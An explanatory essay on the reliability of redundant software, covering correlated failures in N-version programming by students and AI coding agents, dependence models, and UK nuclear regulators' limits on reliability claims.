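A reliable system must have rare joint failures, but Butler and Finelli acknowledge that this does not prove that measuring joint failures is the only way to show that a system is reliable. They allow that somebody might find a different formula in which the joint probabilities drop out or are multiplied by something small, but they consider this very unlikely. In the existing formula, a program's own failure probability of 10^-6 becomes negligible when multiplied by another program's, but a joint failure probability is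 added to the system's failure probability without being multiplied by another small number.

### How little correlation it takes

Covariances are awkward to interpret because they are always tiny when failures are rare. The failure correlation φ is easier to read. It is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two channels' pass/fail records, and a channel that fails with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For two channels, therefore,

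joint failure probability = p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

If both channels have the same small failure probability p, and their failures have correlation φ, the probability that both fail is about p² + φp. When one has failed, the probability that the other fails too is about p + φ. So with a correlation of 0.01, roughly one in a hundred of one channel's failures coincides with a failure of the other.

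The formula shows how demanding the independence assumption is, since p² is right to within a factor of two only if φ is no larger than p. The results for two channels with p = 10^-6 that take one input a second are as follows.

| φ | Joint failure probability per input | Multiple of p² | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-12 | 1 | 31,700 years |
| 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-12 | 2 | 15,800 years |
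| 10^-4 | about 10^-10 | about 100 | about 310 years |
| 0.01 | about 10^-8 | about 10,000 | 3.2 years |
| 0.1 | about 10^-7 | about 100,000 | 116 days |
| 1 | 10^-6 | 1 million | 11.6 days |

Here, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 10,000 times as frequent as they would be under independence, though most research would treat a correlation that small as zero. If every pair among the three voting programs has this correlation, the system fails between 3.6 × 10^-5 and 1.1 × 10^-4 times an hour. That rate is 33 to 100 times lower than a single program's, so the extra programs are well worth having, but it is thousands of times higher than the 1.08 × 10^-8 that independence gives.

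The independence assumption becomes less safe as the channels become more reliable. If φ stays at 0.01 while p falls from 10^-3 to 10^-6, the ratio of the true joint failure probability to the product rises from 11 to about 10,000. The product shrinks with the square of p, while the correlated part shrinks only in proportion to p.

Two programs can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) points out that the correlation between separately developed programs may be negative, particularly if the developers deliberately make them different. However, the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. If each program fails with a small probability p, independence gives a joint failure probability of p². Negative correlation can reduce this by at most p², to zero, while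 positive correlation can increase it by almost p.

φ can also be low when one channel fails every time the other does. Suppose one channel fails on one input in a million, the other fails on one in 10,000, and the second fails on every input that makes the first fail. The second channel then gives no protection when the first fails, yet φ is only about 0.1. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured a φ of 0.916 for two copies of one language model. They warn that differences in failure rates can even reverse which of two pairs seems more strongly correlated. The joint failure probability itself is safer to report.

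### A hundred years without a joint failure

Programs can run side by side for a long time without failing together and still not fail independently. Butler and Finelli illustrate this with three programs that each have a 10^-5 chance of failing in an hour. They calculate that if the programs failed independently, joint failures would occur at a rate on the order of 10^-10 per hour. They then suppose that the true rate is 10^-7, a thousand times higher.

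If the true rate of joint failure is 10^-7 per hour, the testers should expect 0.09 joint failures in a hundred years (876,600 hours) and have a 92 percent chance of seeing none. Each program would fail about nine times. After about 26 separate failures and no joint ones, the testers might well decide that the programs fail independently and claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour. By the rule of three, a century of testing supports only a claim of 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour. The remaining factor of more than 10,000 comes from the assumption of independence.

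The example uses a shortcut that understates the gap between the supposed true rate and the prediction. Squaring an hourly probability gives the chance that two programs both fail during the same hour, but the voter is defeated only if they fail on the same input. The two chances are the same if a program that fails stays failed for the rest of the hour. If each program instead recovers at once and takes one input a second, the joint failure rate predicted by independence is about 8 × 10^-14 per hour for the three programs. The supposed true rate is then about 1.2 million times the prediction, and the testers would still probably see no joint failure in a hundred years.

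A shorter test can mislead in the same way. If each program fails 10^-4 times an hour and joint failures occur 10^-5 times an hour, a year of testing has the same 92 percent chance of producing no joint failure. Testers who assumed independence would claim a joint failure rate of 3 × 10^-8 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

### Why experiments can refute independence but not confirm it

Suppose testers run the same 100 million inputs through the two channels that each fail on one input in a million. Each channel should fail about 100 times. If they fail independently, the expected number of joint failures is 0.0001, so a single one would be strong evidence against independence. If the testers see none, the rule of three limits the joint failure probability to 3 × 10^-8, which still allows a φ of about 0.03 and a true joint failure probability that could be 30,000 times the product of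 the two channels' failure probabilities.

To confirm that the product is right to within a factor of two, testers would need to run about 1.5 × 10^12 inputs without a joint failure, which would take 47,500 years at one input a second. Fast simulation could shorten this greatly, but it would leave doubt about whether the simulated inputs match real ones. A test long enough to confirm the product would also measure how often the pair fails together, so the testers could use that result directly instead of assuming independence.

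Experiments on independence therefore have to use programs that fail together often enough for researchers to observe it. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs used such programs, and its results led them to reject independence. Butler and Finelli argue that if the experiment had found no dependence, the result would have applied to ultra-reliable programs only by extrapolation. Researchers who test ultra-reliable programs instead will probably see no joint failures and learn very little, unless they run what Butler and Finelli call a "Smithsonian" experiment, one that takes centuries to complete.

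*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and test software, sensibly recommends measuring independence directly on the pair of models rather than inferring it from an organisation chart. Such measurements can quickly reveal that two models tend to fail together, but they can show that the models fail independently only down to the failure rates that the tests can reach.

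### Replacing independence with a model of dependence

Engineers could accept that the programs' failures are related and try to predict how strongly. Butler and Finelli consider a general formula that takes quantities testers can measure in a reasonable time, such as each program's own failure probability, and gives the size of the dependence terms. The independence assumption is the simplest such formula, since it always gives zero.

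Butler and Finelli see little hope of deriving any other formula from basic laws, because programming errors arise in people's minds. Experiments could suggest a formula for programs that fail fairly often, but nobody could check that it still holds for programs that almost never fail. A proper check would require testing a large sample of multi-version systems for over 100,000 years each, which is far more work than testing the one system the engineers wanted to approve.

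Littlewood and Strigini also point out that even if earlier projects produced programs with little dependence between their failures, the next project may not. By the rule they use for development methods, even ten successes out of ten would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next pair fails too dependently.

A dependence model can also fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed on 60 percent of tasks, while any two both succeed on 46.5 percent. A standard model, which explains the correlation by one hidden factor common to all three agents, fits these figures perfectly and implies that all three fail together on 20.4 percent of tasks. But the same figures also fit a pattern of failures in which all three fail together on 26.5 percent.

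Testers can't tell which pattern is right by collecting more data on single agents and pairs. More data makes them more certain of the 60 and 46.5 percent, which narrows the margin of error around the model's answer. If the second pattern is the true one, the standard model overstates the chance that all three agents succeed, and the margin eventually excludes the true value. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when a model overstates this chance by a fixed amount, its lower confidence limit becomes almost certain to be too high as the sample grows.

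Their remedy is to consider every pattern of failures compatible with the measurements and report the worst. In one test with a chain of four agents, data on single agents and pairs showed that all four would succeed at least 24.6 percent of the time. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2 percent. This method uses joint test results without assuming anything about dependence. But it cannot provide evidence of events too rare to appear in the tests, so it does not make ultra-high reliability easier to demonstrate.

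### What the argument leaves open

None of this shows that a system of three programs is unreliable. Miller notes that some bridges turned out to be ultra-reliable although nobody could have proved it statistically when they opened. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) cite similar cases in software, where the potentially safety-related functions of control and monitoring systems failed about 4 × 10^-8 times an hour over extensive use. Engineers learned this only after the systems had been in use.

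An assessor with good reasons to expect independence can also conclude more from a test than the rule of three allows. Miller gives the example of an assessor who is 99 percent sure that a program is perfect and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it fails once in a million runs. The same calculation applies to a pair of programs. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that two programs with p = 10^-6 fail independently, and otherwise expects φ to be 0.01. Before any joint testing, the expected joint failure probability is about 10^-10, a hundred times the product, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the failures are not independent. After a billion inputs without a joint failure, that chance has fallen to less than one in a million and adds almost nothing to the expected joint failure probability. A billion inputs take 32 years at one a second, but fast emulators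 could run them much faster.

This approach reaches 10^-12 with a thousandth of the usual testing only because the assessor has ruled out everything between independence and a φ of 0.01. If φ might be 10^-4, the same test would most likely produce no joint failure and would barely change the assessor's mind. Miller himself doubted that people would find such an extreme prior credible, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify ignoring the values in between.

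Tests of the separate channels also have some value. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, consider a two-channel shutdown system and treat the failure probabilities of the two channels and of the pair as three linked unknowns. They imagine 100 failure-free tests of one channel alone, followed by 50 of both channels together. The usual confidence calculation gives less confidence in the pair than in the single channel, which must be wrong because the pair can't be less reliable than one of its channels. Their Bayesian method avoids this mistake, but the assessor must start with a joint prior for all three unknowns, including how strongly the failures are correlated. They report that research has found no simple upper limit for that correlation.

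Engineers can also look for evidence of independence in how the channels are built. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, recommends examining shared services, electrical and mechanical separation, and operating and maintenance arrangements. It also warns that using different technologies does not by itself make channels independent, and that engineers must show the benefit for each relevant way of failing. Such an analysis can rule out a common power supply as a cause of joint failure, but it is much less able to rule out a misunderstanding shared by two programming teams, because nobody has a complete list of possible misunderstandings.

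In some designs, an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a conventional channel backed by one so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. If it isn't, the assessor can assume the worst, that it fails whenever the conventional channel does. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the conventional channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. With values of 10^-4 and 10^-2, for example, the limit is 10^-6. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also use this product in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, but they address the problem that an assessor is usually unsure of both numbers.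 The two uncertainties may be related, for instance if both depend on trust in the same specification. The method also needs a channel simple enough to be plausibly perfect, and few people would describe a full flight-control program that way.

The obstacle is also much smaller when the target is less strict. For a target of one joint failure in a million inputs, testers can feasibly test the pair directly, without assuming independence. Programs that fail more often than that produce enough joint failures for researchers to study how and why separately written versions fail on the same inputs.

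## Programs written separately by students and by AI coding agents

In N-version programming, N teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority output. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in 1978. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Supporters expected such programs to fail independently, or nearly so. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported the first experiment designed to test that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Forty years later, researchers repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers.

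### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The task came from an aerospace company. Each program received up to 100 points from a simulated radar and had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To decide, it checked fifteen geometrical conditions, such as whether three successive points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It produced 241 yes-or-no values, including the launch decision, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any value was wrong.

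Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, which an earlier research team had used and corrected. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million test cases.

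Most of the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. The median program failed 97 times in a million. The worst failed 9,656 times, just over half of all failures in the experiment.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many joint failures these individual failure rates would produce by chance. If the programs fail independently with probabilities p1 to p27, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

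P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

The chance that only program i fails is P0 × pi/(1 − pi). Summing this over the 27 programs gives P1, the chance of exactly one failure, so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P0 − P1. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code about this and later experiments, gives a figure of 127 expected joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. The standard deviation is about 11, so this was 100 standard deviations more than expected.

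Exactly two programs failed on 551 of those 1,255 inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two inputs. An input on which eight programs fail is a joint failure for 28 different pairs, so the excess over what independence would produce is larger when counted by pairs. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, 36 times as many as expected if failures were independent. Some pairs failed together far more often. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them, compared with 0.3 joint failures expected for that pair under independence.

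Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. One condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which some students did by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. The faults that only one program had tended to be simpler slips, such as using the wrong array index.

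### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), criticised the experiment repeatedly. They called the students' work casual, thought 200 acceptance tests far too few, and considered the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. They pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

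Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and had never tested whether their programs failed independently. Faults in different parts of two programs can look unrelated and still make both programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ. In response to the criticism that the programmers were inexperienced, Knight and Leveson noted that one Irvine programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, and that this programmer's program had failures that correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

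The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, and later evidence supports it. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) studied twenty versions of an aerospace program, written by sixty programmers at four universities, in work for NASA. They also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, and their group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

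Better methods do help, as the critics argued. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter rules for handling questions about the specification and much more acceptance testing. Eleven of its twelve programs ended with no known fault, which left few faults that the programs could share. But ordinary testing may remove unshared faults more readily than shared ones. In a reactor-protection experiment that Bishop also reviews, the specification, which all the teams had in common, was the source of 12 of the 104 faults but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing.

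Bishop also raises a doubt about the launch task. Many of its conditions are true if at least one set of points has some property. If a program misjudges one set, another set with the property hides the mistake. The mistake shows only when no other set has the property, and on those inputs the mistakes in all the programs show at once. Bishop calls this error masking. When an output is true if any one of several internal conditions is true, and the internal errors are independent, the programs fail together about 1/P times as often as they would if their failures were independent, where P is the probability that the correct output is false. For example, if the correct output is false on one input in fifty, joint failures are about fifty times as frequent, even though no two programmers made the same mistake.

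He estimates that masking could multiply joint failures by 10 to 100 in the launch task, so that task may be close to a worst case. The factor of 36 for an average pair lies within that range. But the NASA program gave little scope for masking, and its versions still failed together too often.

### Hard inputs and the variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs should be expected to fail together even if their programmers work in complete isolation. They considered all the programs that a development process might produce and defined the difficulty function θ(x) as the probability that one drawn at random fails on input x. The failure probability averaged over all programs and inputs is therefore the mean of θ.

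Now draw two programs separately. On any particular input x they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the inputs gives

joint failure probability = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The variance in difficulty across inputs adds to that probability unless every input is equally difficult. Some inputs are almost always harder than others, so two programs from the same process will on average fail together more often than if they failed independently.

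The effect can be large. Suppose 1 percent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest never cause a failure. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 1 percent of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate of one in a million expected if failures were independent. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

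In examples of this kind, the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected under independence depends only on how rare the hard inputs are. If better work reduces hard inputs from 1 percent of all inputs to 0.1 percent, joint failures become ten times rarer, but the ratio rises from 100 to 1,000.

In the same model, a majority vote of three programs fails on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is lower than θ if θ is below one half and higher if θ is above it. At the example's difficulty of 0.1, voting makes failures 3.6 times rarer, but if the programs failed independently, it would make them more than 300 times rarer. On inputs that most programs get wrong, voting does harm, and adding more programs increases it. No input in Knight and Leveson's experiment was that hard. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so a vote among all 27 would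 have been right every time.

Engineers can't use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs, and a project usually has two or three. The result is also an average over all the pairs a process could produce, so a particular pair may never fail together, or it may behave like programs 8 and 20.

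### Two different ways of writing the program

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two programs from different processes, for example with different languages, tools or testing methods. Each process has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

joint failure probability = (mean of θA)(mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

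A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose each process has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs, as before, and zero on the rest. The result depends on how many hard inputs the two processes share.

| Share of hard inputs common to both | Joint failure probability | Multiple of the product |
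|---|---|---|
| All | 10^-4 | 100 |
| A tenth | 10^-5 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 10^-6 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the overlap to a tenth makes joint failures ten times rarer, but the two programs still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Joint failures become rarer than under independence only if the two processes share fewer than one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

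Negative dependence does occur. Bishop describes pairs of faults from a reactor-protection experiment that could never cause a joint failure. One fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0, so one of the two programs always gave the correct value. He also found pairs with strong positive dependence in the same experiment.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's single-process result as the worst case. In general, if one program comes from process A and the other from process B, their rate of joint failure is no higher than the average of the rates for a pair from A and a pair from B. But if B is much worse than A, two programs from A may be the better choice.

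### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Coding agents have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. Together, the systems ran 23 models, and each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust.

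Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program or crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, so the median program had no failures, compared with 97 for the median student program. This doesn't show that the agents are better than professional programmers. The Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's.

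The programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The dependence was just as clear within each language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.7, and the Python group and the Rust group each had 419 as well.

The number 419 recurs because of one mistake. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and programs mostly failed on the two that concern points separated by others in the list. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary if the points form an obtuse triangle. These programs therefore reported that some points did not fit when they did.

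Ron and colleagues attribute much of the joint failure to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They identify one real ambiguity, about how to measure an angle, but the circle mistake didn't come from ambiguity. The specification clearly requires checking whether the points can be contained in a circle of the given radius. The programs failed because they used a familiar formula for a slightly different problem. Agents from different makers used this formula in all three languages.

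The published figures show how many programs shared the mistake. They match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared about ten further failures. The third circle condition, which concerns three successive points, needs the same test, yet few programs failed on it. Error masking may explain this, since an input usually contains many sets of successive points and a mistake about one set rarely changes the answer.

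### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and combined each group's outputs by vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average of 387 failures per program is misleading because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the total. Without that program, the average is 173. The effect of voting is clearer when failures caused by the shared mistake are counted separately from the rest.

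| Cause of failure | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |

Voting removed almost all the failures unique to one program, including nearly all of the worst program's, but it did little to prevent failures from the shared mistake. A randomly chosen program had a 37.5 percent chance of containing that mistake, and a group of three had a 31 percent chance of including at least two programs with it. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the average failure count more than 1,200-fold instead of threefold.

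Most of the failure-free groups also had a clean record because at least two of their three programs never failed. This was true of 10,296 of the 11,844 groups, which drew on 27 failure-free programs. Bishop's 1995 formula gives the probability that a group of three has a majority of faultless programs as p²(3 − 2p), where p is the fraction of programs with no faults. For 27 programs out of 48 that gives 59 percent, and the actual share of all groups was 60 percent. Only the remaining 1,548 failure-free groups avoided failure by combining programs that failed on different inputs.

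A program that is "failure-free" over a million tests is only shown, by the rule of three, to have a failure rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence. An experiment of this size can't confirm that programs with lower failure rates fail independently.

Larger groups would have done better. The shared mistake affected 18 of the 48 programs, less than half, so a vote among all 48 would have had no failures in the million inputs. Knight and Leveson had suggested using more versions to reach a required reliability, and coding agents make this practical. Adding versions works only if no input makes most of the programs fail, and nobody can be sure of that in advance, especially when the models were trained on much the same text and code.

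Choosing a good agent would also have worked. All eleven OpenAI Codex programs that passed the acceptance test were failure-free. But each combination of agent, model and language had only one attempt, so the ranking might differ in another run.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification with one dominant mistake is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages and with three styles of prompt, five times per combination. The models were mostly small or a few years old, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, and discarded programs that failed any of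 three basic tests.

The score for each pair of programs is the number of joint failures minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the programs fail independently, the score is about zero. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge-case inputs, such as the largest or smallest values allowed.

Part of the gap between those two numbers comes from the number of tests, because the score grows with it. For T tests, the score equals φ × √(T − 1), where φ is the failure correlation. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. If the scores cover all of them, φ was roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases, so dependence was only moderately stronger on edge cases. Both values are very high, though they describe only programs that had failed at least one test.

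Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline treats every test as equally hard. Some of the measured dependence therefore comes from differences in difficulty between tests and would appear even if the models had nothing in common. This makes the score a poor measure of how alike the models are. The joint failures are still just as harmful to a system that relies on voting, since variation in difficulty is the cause of joint failure that Eckhardt and Lee identified.

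Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting improved on a single program. They counted a group as successful on a problem if its majority passed every test, and compared the improvement with what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

| Group | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
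| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. This is good evidence that using different models reduces joint failures but leaves many of them.

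The gain was small in absolute terms. The average success rate rose from 88 percent for one program to 90 percent for three and 91 percent for five. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, whose programs succeeded 98 percent of the time. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 percent. Including weaker models in a vote can make it less reliable than the strongest model alone, and pairing a good development process with a poor one can have the same effect.

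The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They judged the grid by overall quantities such as its size and ignored how the values were arranged. Programs with such a fault can have a low correlation (φ) on one set of tests and fail together on another, so a low φ is stronger evidence about the test inputs than about the models.

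Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems favor independence because they are precise and have a single correct answer, and they infer that failures on larger, vaguer tasks would be less independent. This is plausible for mistakes caused by a vague specification. But the inference is uncertain, because a short contest problem may have only one or two natural solutions, while a larger task gives programmers more ways to differ.

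### Whether several versions are worth having

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that N-version programming is worthwhile even though the versions fail together. A developer who can afford three programs of ordinary quality can instead spend the money on one excellent program. From the published data, Hatton concluded that the three ordinary programs would usually be more reliable, and that their advantage would grow as the required reliability increased.

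Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average group of three student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed 19 times less often than an average single program. Littlewood and colleagues also describe a commercial-standard experiment in which a second version masked about 70 percent of the first version's failures. Extra testing of one program brings diminishing returns, so achieving the same improvement through testing might have cost more than writing the second version.

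Littlewood, Popov and Strigini object to Hatton's extrapolation, which requires the advantage of voting to grow as the programs improve. They tested this on the student programs by removing the worst ones, to imitate a better development process. The advantage fell from 19 to 7 with four programs removed, then rose to 92 with fifteen removed. This broadly supports Hatton, although the highest values rest on very few joint failures. The NASA programs, which ran under six conditions, mostly showed the opposite.

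| Average failure probability of one program | Advantage of three programs voting |
|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 2.1 times |
| 0.000073 | 4.3 times |
| 0.000083 | 4.9 times |
| 0.00047 | 3.4 times |
| 0.0064 | 64 times |
| 0.029 | 12 times |

Voting helped least where the NASA programs were most reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini admit that neither experiment was designed to test how reliability affects the benefit of voting. They conclude that the benefit can grow or shrink as programs become more reliable, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen. The coding agents' results fit the less encouraging pattern, since their programs failed less often than the students' programs but voting made failures only three times rarer.

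An average also doesn't guarantee the reliability of any particular system. Some groups of three student programs were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Separate development can have drawbacks too. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

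Several versions can be useful even without a vote. Bishop reports that comparing the outputs of separately written reactor-protection programs revealed 31 of their 33 faults. Among the 48 coding-agent programs, at least two programs had the shared circle mistake in 31 percent of groups of three, but all three had it in only 5 percent. On the 419 inputs, a system that stopped whenever its programs disagreed would therefore have gone wrong much less often than one that followed the majority. A nuclear reactor can shut down safely when its programs disagree, but an airliner's flight controls have to keep working.

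## Nuclear reactor protection systems and limits on what may be claimed

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down when they reach dangerous levels. Shutting down is the safe choice, so either of two channels can order it alone. The system also rarely has to act, so testers can use short simulated emergencies instead of long hours of operation. Both features make it easier to assess than a flight-control system. Even so, tests can't show that a system meets the strictest requirements, and British regulators have had to decide how far a second channel can compensate for this.

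### Sizewell B and the UK EPR

The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had to have a probability of failure on demand of no more than 10^-7, or one failure in ten million demands. Littlewood and Rushby, one of whom worked on the assessment in the early 1990s, describe its two channels. The primary system is a computer with about 100,000 lines of code, which also tests its own hardware. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the primary system had to achieve only 10^-3. The secondary system does far less and uses hard-wired circuits instead of software.

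The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, explains how the two figures combine in a guide for its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). Typically, 10^-3 for the primary system is multiplied by 10^-4 for the secondary to give the required 10^-7. The justification relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple and hardware-based.

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities requires far less testing than measuring the pair directly. At 99 percent confidence, it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to show a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand, 46,000 to show 10^-4 and 46 million to show 10^-7. If each simulated demand lasts a minute, testers could examine the two systems separately in five weeks, while a direct test of the pair would take 88 years.

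The result is sensitive to small amounts of dependence between the systems. If they fail independently, the primary system fails on one in a thousand of the demands where the secondary system fails. If it failed on one in a hundred of those demands, the pair would fail ten times as often as the requirement allows. Using different technologies rules out some causes of joint failure, such as the same programming error in both systems, but both designs could still rely on the same mistake about how the reactor behaves in a particular accident.

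The UK EPR, a later reactor of French design, had a stricter requirement, which Littlewood and Strigini give as 10^-9 per demand, a hundred times lower than Sizewell B's. They found it discouraging that methods of assessment had not improved to match. Two computers, each with a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand, would miss this target by a factor of ten even if they failed independently. Designers therefore need a better second channel or a third one, and each additional channel needs its own argument for independence. The EPRs under construction at Hinkley Point C have a non-computerised safety system as well as their digital ones.

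### How much a regulator accepts for software

A claim limit is the lowest failure probability that a regulator will accept as a claim for a type of system, whatever the evidence. British draft guidance from 1991 set it at 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software in nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini cite this as one way to avoid the problem of ultra-high reliability. If nobody can show that software is reliable enough, engineers can design the plant so that it doesn't depend so heavily on any one program.

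ONR still considers 10^-4 the lowest probability of failure on demand that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system in the most important class, though it would assess a case for a lower figure if software engineering advanced far enough. The limits for the next two classes are 10^-3 and 10^-2. Without a robust justification, an operator should claim no lower than about 0.3 for any computer-based system.

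The 10^-4 limit is close to what testing can feasibly demonstrate, but ONR does not accept tests alone. The operator must also show that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, and an independent team must examine the finished product. For the most important systems, engineers should translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them and also review the production process for similar errors.

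ONR requires 95 to 99 percent confidence in a failure probability used as a safety claim. A probabilistic safety analysis, which models a plant's overall risk, usually uses a best estimate at 50 percent confidence. At that level, 7,000 failure-free tests support a failure probability of 10^-4, so a system that had passed 46,000 tests could enter the analysis with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^-5. ONR may accept a figure below 10^-4 in the risk analysis, but not as the safety claim.

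ONR also tells inspectors to watch for operators who combine several small reliability claims. If three ordinary control systems can each stop an accident nine times out of ten, multiplying their failure probabilities gives 10^-3. ONR thinks operators should normally claim a combined failure probability no lower than about 10^-1 for such systems, because their software may share faults that are difficult to find.

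Despite considerable research, ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based protection systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their claimed failure probabilities. When a plant needs a failure probability below 10^-4, ONR therefore expects the second system to be simple and hardware-based. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, after a detailed examination of precedents, research and everything that could make them fail together.

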